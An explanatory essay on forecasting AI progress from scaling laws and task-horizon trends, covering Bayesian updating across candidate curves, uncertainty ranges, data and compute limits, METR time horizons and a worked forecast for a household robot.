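A scaling paper usually gives one curve, which predicts one loss for each larger model. A forecaster needs a range of outcomes with probabilities, often for an ability rather than a loss. The forecast also depends on things outside the curve, such as whether anyone will collect the data. When the evidence is thin, a reasonable procedure has seven steps:

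1. Grade the claim from level 1 to level 5 by its experiments, not its headline, and treat anything above that level as unproven.
2. Write down how likely the trend is to continue before looking at the new runs.
3. Fit several curves and weight each by how well it explains the runs.
4. Widen the range as the forecast moves away from the largest run.
5. Check that the data and compute will exist by the forecast date.
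6. Convert the whole range of losses into the ability in question.
7. Name a result that would change the forecast, and calculate by how much.

### Two starting points

Forecasters can reasonably disagree about how much to believe a new scaling claim before they look at the runs behind it. One reason to start with high confidence is that similar laws have appeared in so many other domains. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, with only small changes to the recipe. The loss followed a power law in every domain. Villalobos, who reviewed dozens of papers for the research group Epoch AI, concluded that loss scales predictably for "a vast collection of architectures and tasks".

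The other view starts from a lower probability because a team that finds no law may never publish. Villalobos collected papers that reported scaling laws, proposed formulas for them or tried to explain them, so a failed search was unlikely to be included. Suppose 100 teams look for a law in new domains and 50 find one. If all 50 successes but only 10 failures are published, 83% of the published attempts will be successes. Nobody seems to have measured the success rate across all attempts.

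Performance on downstream tasks also often stops improving while loss keeps falling, as it does in protein fitness prediction. Villalobos found scaling laws less universal for downstream tasks, and cites work showing that breaks in the trend are hard to predict from small runs.

If a team has a sound scaling ladder, it seems fair to give around an 80% probability that loss will stay near the trend for another tenfold increase in scale. For a task metric, 40% to 50% is safer, since Lourie, Hu and Cho could predict only 39% of language tasks from loss. These figures are judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

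### Borrowing an exponent

Other domains can also suggest a typical exponent. Henighan and colleagues reported twelve exponents for model size, from 0.037 for caption text to 0.24 for video. Making a model ten times larger removes 8% of the reducible loss at the lowest exponent and 42% at the highest. The twelve exponents average 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The four-size ladder shows how strongly these figures would influence a forecast. With 2% noise, the ladder's own estimate of the exponent is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.17. If we weight each estimate by one over its squared uncertainty, the combined exponent is

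(0.14/0.07² + 0.30/0.17²) / (1/0.07² + 1/0.17²) ≈ 0.16

The borrowed exponents have about six times the weight of the four runs, and in this case they move the estimate away from the true value of 0.30. Doubling the borrowed exponents' spread to 0.14 gives a combined exponent of 0.20, which is still too low but depends more on the four runs.

A wider spread is sensible because the twelve exponents are not independent. One laboratory measured nearly all of them on similar networks, and five come from the same collection of photographs in different formats. Shrinking those photographs from 32 pixels across to 8 raised the exponent from 0.13 to 0.24.

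Henighan's team also found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7 in every domain, where C is compute, and called these exponents "nearly universal". Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent for language at about 0.5. For particle jets, Uslu and colleagues measured 0.21 (range 0.17 to 0.30). With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be 25 times larger if the exponent were 0.7, but only 2.6 times larger if it were 0.21. The early agreement between domains probably came partly from training every model in a similar way.

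### Updating on the four-size ladder

To update a belief, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one curve than under the other. For the four-size ladder with 2% noise, the straight line's squared errors add up to 2.1 times the noise variance, while the curve with a floor fits exactly. The likelihood ratio is therefore e^(2.1/2), or about 2.8 to 1 in favor of the floor. A forecaster who began with even odds should now give the floor a probability of about 74%.

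Suppose the team then trains a model with 1.02 billion parameters, 16 times the size of the largest model in the ladder, and its loss falls on the floor curve. By the prediction-error formula, the straight line's prediction for this run is off by 3.14 standard errors. This gives a further likelihood ratio of e^(3.14²/2), or about 140, favoring the floor curve.

| Prior odds on a floor | After the four runs | After the larger run |
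|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 1,600 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.7 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

After four runs, two people with different priors still disagree about which curve is more likely. After the fifth run, both are nearly certain.

For simplicity, this calculation treats the two forecasts as equally wide. The floor curve's forecast at that size is about 1.7 times as wide because the curve has an extra fitted parameter. Accounting for this lowers the even-odds result from 400 to 1 to roughly 230 to 1.

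Mistakes in training limit the odds further, because a badly tuned large model can look like a floor. If one large run in 50 goes wrong by enough to mimic a floor, the fifth run can't multiply the odds by much more than 50, however closely it fits the curve. The odds also compare only two curves, and both could be wrong.

### Keeping several curves

A plateau is a third possibility, because the four runs don't show that the loss will keep falling beyond 64 million parameters. The table gives each curve's forecast, and the last row shows how far the highest is above the lowest.

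| Curve | 256 million parameters | 1.02 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.44 |
| Power law with a floor | 2.19 | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| Plateau from 64 million | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 11% | 22% | 59% |

A forecaster might give the plateau a 15% probability and split the rest according to the odds above, which leaves about 63% for the floor and 22% for the straight line. Since both of the less likely curves have a probability above 10%, an 80% range for the model with 64 billion parameters has to run from about 1.44 to 2.29. For 256 million parameters, the range needs to cover only 2.06 to 2.29, plus noise.

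The choice of formula matters even with plenty of data. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to the runs that used less compute in a large public set of language models, then predicted the results of 112 runs that used more. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, and Hoffmann's had nearly four times that.

The differences are larger where data are scarce, as they are in most new domains. *Practical Scaling Laws* tested formulas on small image, physics and language experiments that repeated their training data. Hoffmann's formula had a typical error of 17% to 39% when predicting the runs with the most compute, compared with 2% to 10% on five published sets of language-model runs. A forecaster who uses the usual error from the language literature will therefore be overconfident about a domain with little data.

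Forecasts a short way beyond the data are much safer than long ones. *M3* left out each of its five model sizes in turn and predicted the missing losses from the other four. For the largest model, about 3.5 times the size of the next largest, the average error was 0.53%, even though the fitted exponent was uncertain by a factor of about two.

### Converting a range of losses into an ability

The forecaster should convert every loss in the range into the task metric, not just the middle one. For the 20-step job described earlier, suppose that losses per step of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 are equally likely. The success rates are then 37%, 14% and 2%, which average 17%. Converting the average loss of 0.117 gives only 10%, and reporting that figure alone omits the one-in-three chance that the model will almost never finish.

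### Methods that give ranges

Some recent methods produce a range directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a transformer to continue scaling curves. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, of which some fell smoothly, some fell with breaks, and the rest fell, rose and fell again. The network learned to predict probabilities for the later points of each curve from the early ones. Given a real ladder, it produces a range of continuations in a single step.

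On average, its central forecasts beat those of standard formulas on real image and language curves. Its ranges were less reliable. Across four groups of curves, the share of outcomes that fell within a range typically differed from the stated confidence by 23 to 34 percentage points (a mean squared gap of 0.051 to 0.115). Most of the alternatives did worse.

The artificial curves used for training also build in the assumption that a curve still falling at the end of its observed part will have no new break afterwards. Lee and colleagues chose this because surprise breaks are so hard to predict that allowing for them made the ranges excessively wide. Such a break is the main risk for a forecaster worried about a plateau, so the range needs some extra probability for one.

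*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network on 9,504 accuracy histories from real language model training runs and uses it to predict ranges for later accuracy scores. The ranges were meant to contain 80% of those scores and contained 77.6%. A version without access to the models' losses reached 74.6%. These are good results, but no new domain has a comparable archive of training runs.

*Practical Scaling Laws* recommends conformal prediction, which sets the width of a forecast range from the errors on runs left out of the fit instead of relying on the formula's own margins. But the method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, so errors on runs twice as large are weak evidence about the error on a run a thousand times larger.

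A more precise scaling fit doesn't always narrow the range of a forecast. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) built 95% intervals for benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. Their width came mainly from real differences between models, not from uncertainty in the fit.

### Forecasts made in advance

Advance forecasts have been good for loss and more mixed for abilities. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss and registered forecasts of its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and then fitted the average negative logarithm of the pass rate as a power law in compute.

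The forecast for the third-easiest group, made from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was very accurate. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. These forecasts are level 5 evidence, but they cover only problems that smaller models could already solve sometimes. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

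In particle physics, Uslu and colleagues say that earlier teams had fitted scaling laws only after finishing all their runs. Uslu and colleagues made accurate forecasts in advance, but they could not locate the floor from their data, because values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. Their success is therefore good evidence that a forecast for the next model of that kind will hold, but weak evidence for a forecast about a model a million times larger.

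Kaplan's advice on model size is the best-known extrapolation that misled people. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that their scaling laws contradicted each other far beyond their largest models. At that scale, their compute law, which was based on slow growth in data, predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed for that much data. They expected their predictions to fail before the two curves crossed, but the crossing point was very sensitive to the exponents. Any team with separate laws for compute and data can check for the same contradiction without training another model.

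This record probably looks better than it should, because a company can choose which forecasts to announce. A forecast registered publicly before the run deserves more weight than one first published with its result.

### Whether the data and compute will exist

A scaling trend may continue but require more resources than are available. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* derives that if excess loss falls with exponent α, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the resource. For robots, Sartor and Thompson's average data exponent of 0.155 on unfamiliar tasks implies about 88 times the data. For particle jets, the exponent of 0.059 implies about 120,000 times. The jet collection already contains a billion examples, so a forecast that relies on data alone to halve the excess loss is not credible.

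Compute can run out before data does. A forecast for a model a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times more data, assumes a millionfold increase in compute.

Repeating data helps up to a point. *Practical Scaling Laws* proposes a formula that counts unique examples, D, separately from the total number of examples the model sees, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

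L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms in h describe a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model so large that it overfits its data. More passes over the same data shrink the second term but not the third. With D fixed, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited compute. A forecaster should therefore ask how much new data a team can get, as well as how long it can train.

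### Forecasts from task trends

Some forecasts use no scaling law and instead extrapolate the performance of successive models over time. The best-known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human professional, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to existing benchmarks and to self-driving cars.

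In software, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

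The growth rate matters far more than the starting level. Over five years, 0.6 doublings a year multiplies the horizon by 8, while three a year multiplies it by about 33,000. A forecaster who applies the software trend to robots has therefore already made the most important assumption. METR also warns that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to run and score, and that it had few domains with short horizons, so its selection may lean towards fast-moving domains.

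Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The data can also be thin. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks.

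Even so, trend forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a software horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours by March, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

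The original range was too narrow because it left only a 20% chance of growth faster than the recent rate. From five hours, the long-run rate of doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, and the recent rate of doubling every four months gives 40. Cotra's percentiles almost exactly matched these two figures.

METR's newer results show where these trends apply less well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that progress was still fast but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker on work that requires judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

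Task trends deserve more weight than a scaling law in forecasting how good the best systems will be on a given date, because a trend includes the combined effect of better methods, more data and more spending, while a scaling law holds the recipe fixed. Extrapolating a trend requires a long record on similar tasks, a test that the best systems have not yet mastered, and resources that can keep growing at the same rate. A scaling law is more useful for deciding whether one team should collect ten times more data, because a trend can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of other changes.

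### A worked forecast for a household robot

Suppose a company trains a household robot on 10,000 hours of recordings. It fails 40% of 400 trials in unfamiliar homes, and the company wants to forecast its success rate two years later. The evidence that more data helps such robots is at level 1, with a tentative level 3 law for a few tasks, so the exponent needs a wide range. Let m be the factor by which the data grow, α the exponent and e the failure rate that more data cannot remove. The future failure rate is

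F = e + (0.40 − e)·m^(−α)

The forecast assumes that the three quantities are independent and have these probabilities:

| Quantity | Assumed values |
|---|---|
| Data after two years | 30,000 hours (30%), 100,000 (50%), 300,000 (20%) |
| Exponent | 0 (20%), 0.10 (25%), 0.16 (30%), 0.28 (25%) |
| Failures that data cannot remove | 0% or 10% (50% each) |

The two largest exponents are close to Sartor and Thompson's averages for unfamiliar tasks and for all tasks. The exponent of 0.10 allows for publication bias, and an exponent of zero means that gains have stalled.

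Working through the combinations gives a median success rate of 68%, with an 80% range from 60% to 78%. The low end is the current success rate because the forecast includes a one-in-five chance that more data brings no gain. Each test of 400 trials adds a sampling margin of up to about 5 percentage points.

The supply of data depends on how the company collects it. At the DROID project's pace of 7 hours per person a year, recording another 90,000 hours in two years would take more than 6,000 people. Xiaomi has already gathered over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers, so the middle assumption is realistic for a well-funded company that uses these grippers, provided the recordings cover many different homes.

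This forecast assumes the training method stays fixed, which is unlikely over two years. Suppose changes to the method multiply the predicted failure rate by 1, 0.7 or 0.4, with equal probability. The median success rate then rises to 78%, and the 80% range is 65% to 89%.

METR's figure for self-driving offers a rough check. If the robot's average time between failures also doubles 0.6 times a year, and failures occur at a constant rate during a task, its success rate would reach about 80% in two years. That is close to the second median, but driving and housework differ enough that the agreement could be luck.

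A company deciding whether to pay for more recordings should use the first range. An investor asking how good the robot will be should use the second, because it accounts for improvements in methods.

Before spending the whole budget, the company should test the forecast by keeping the method unchanged and running 400 new trials. If the failure rate is still 40% at 30,000 hours, the probability that gains have stalled rises from 20% to about 45%. If it is still 40% at 100,000 hours, that probability exceeds 80%, and the company should stop paying for more of the same recordings. If the failure rate instead falls to 21% at 100,000 hours, the probability of the largest exponent rises from 25% to nearly 90%, which would justify collecting more.
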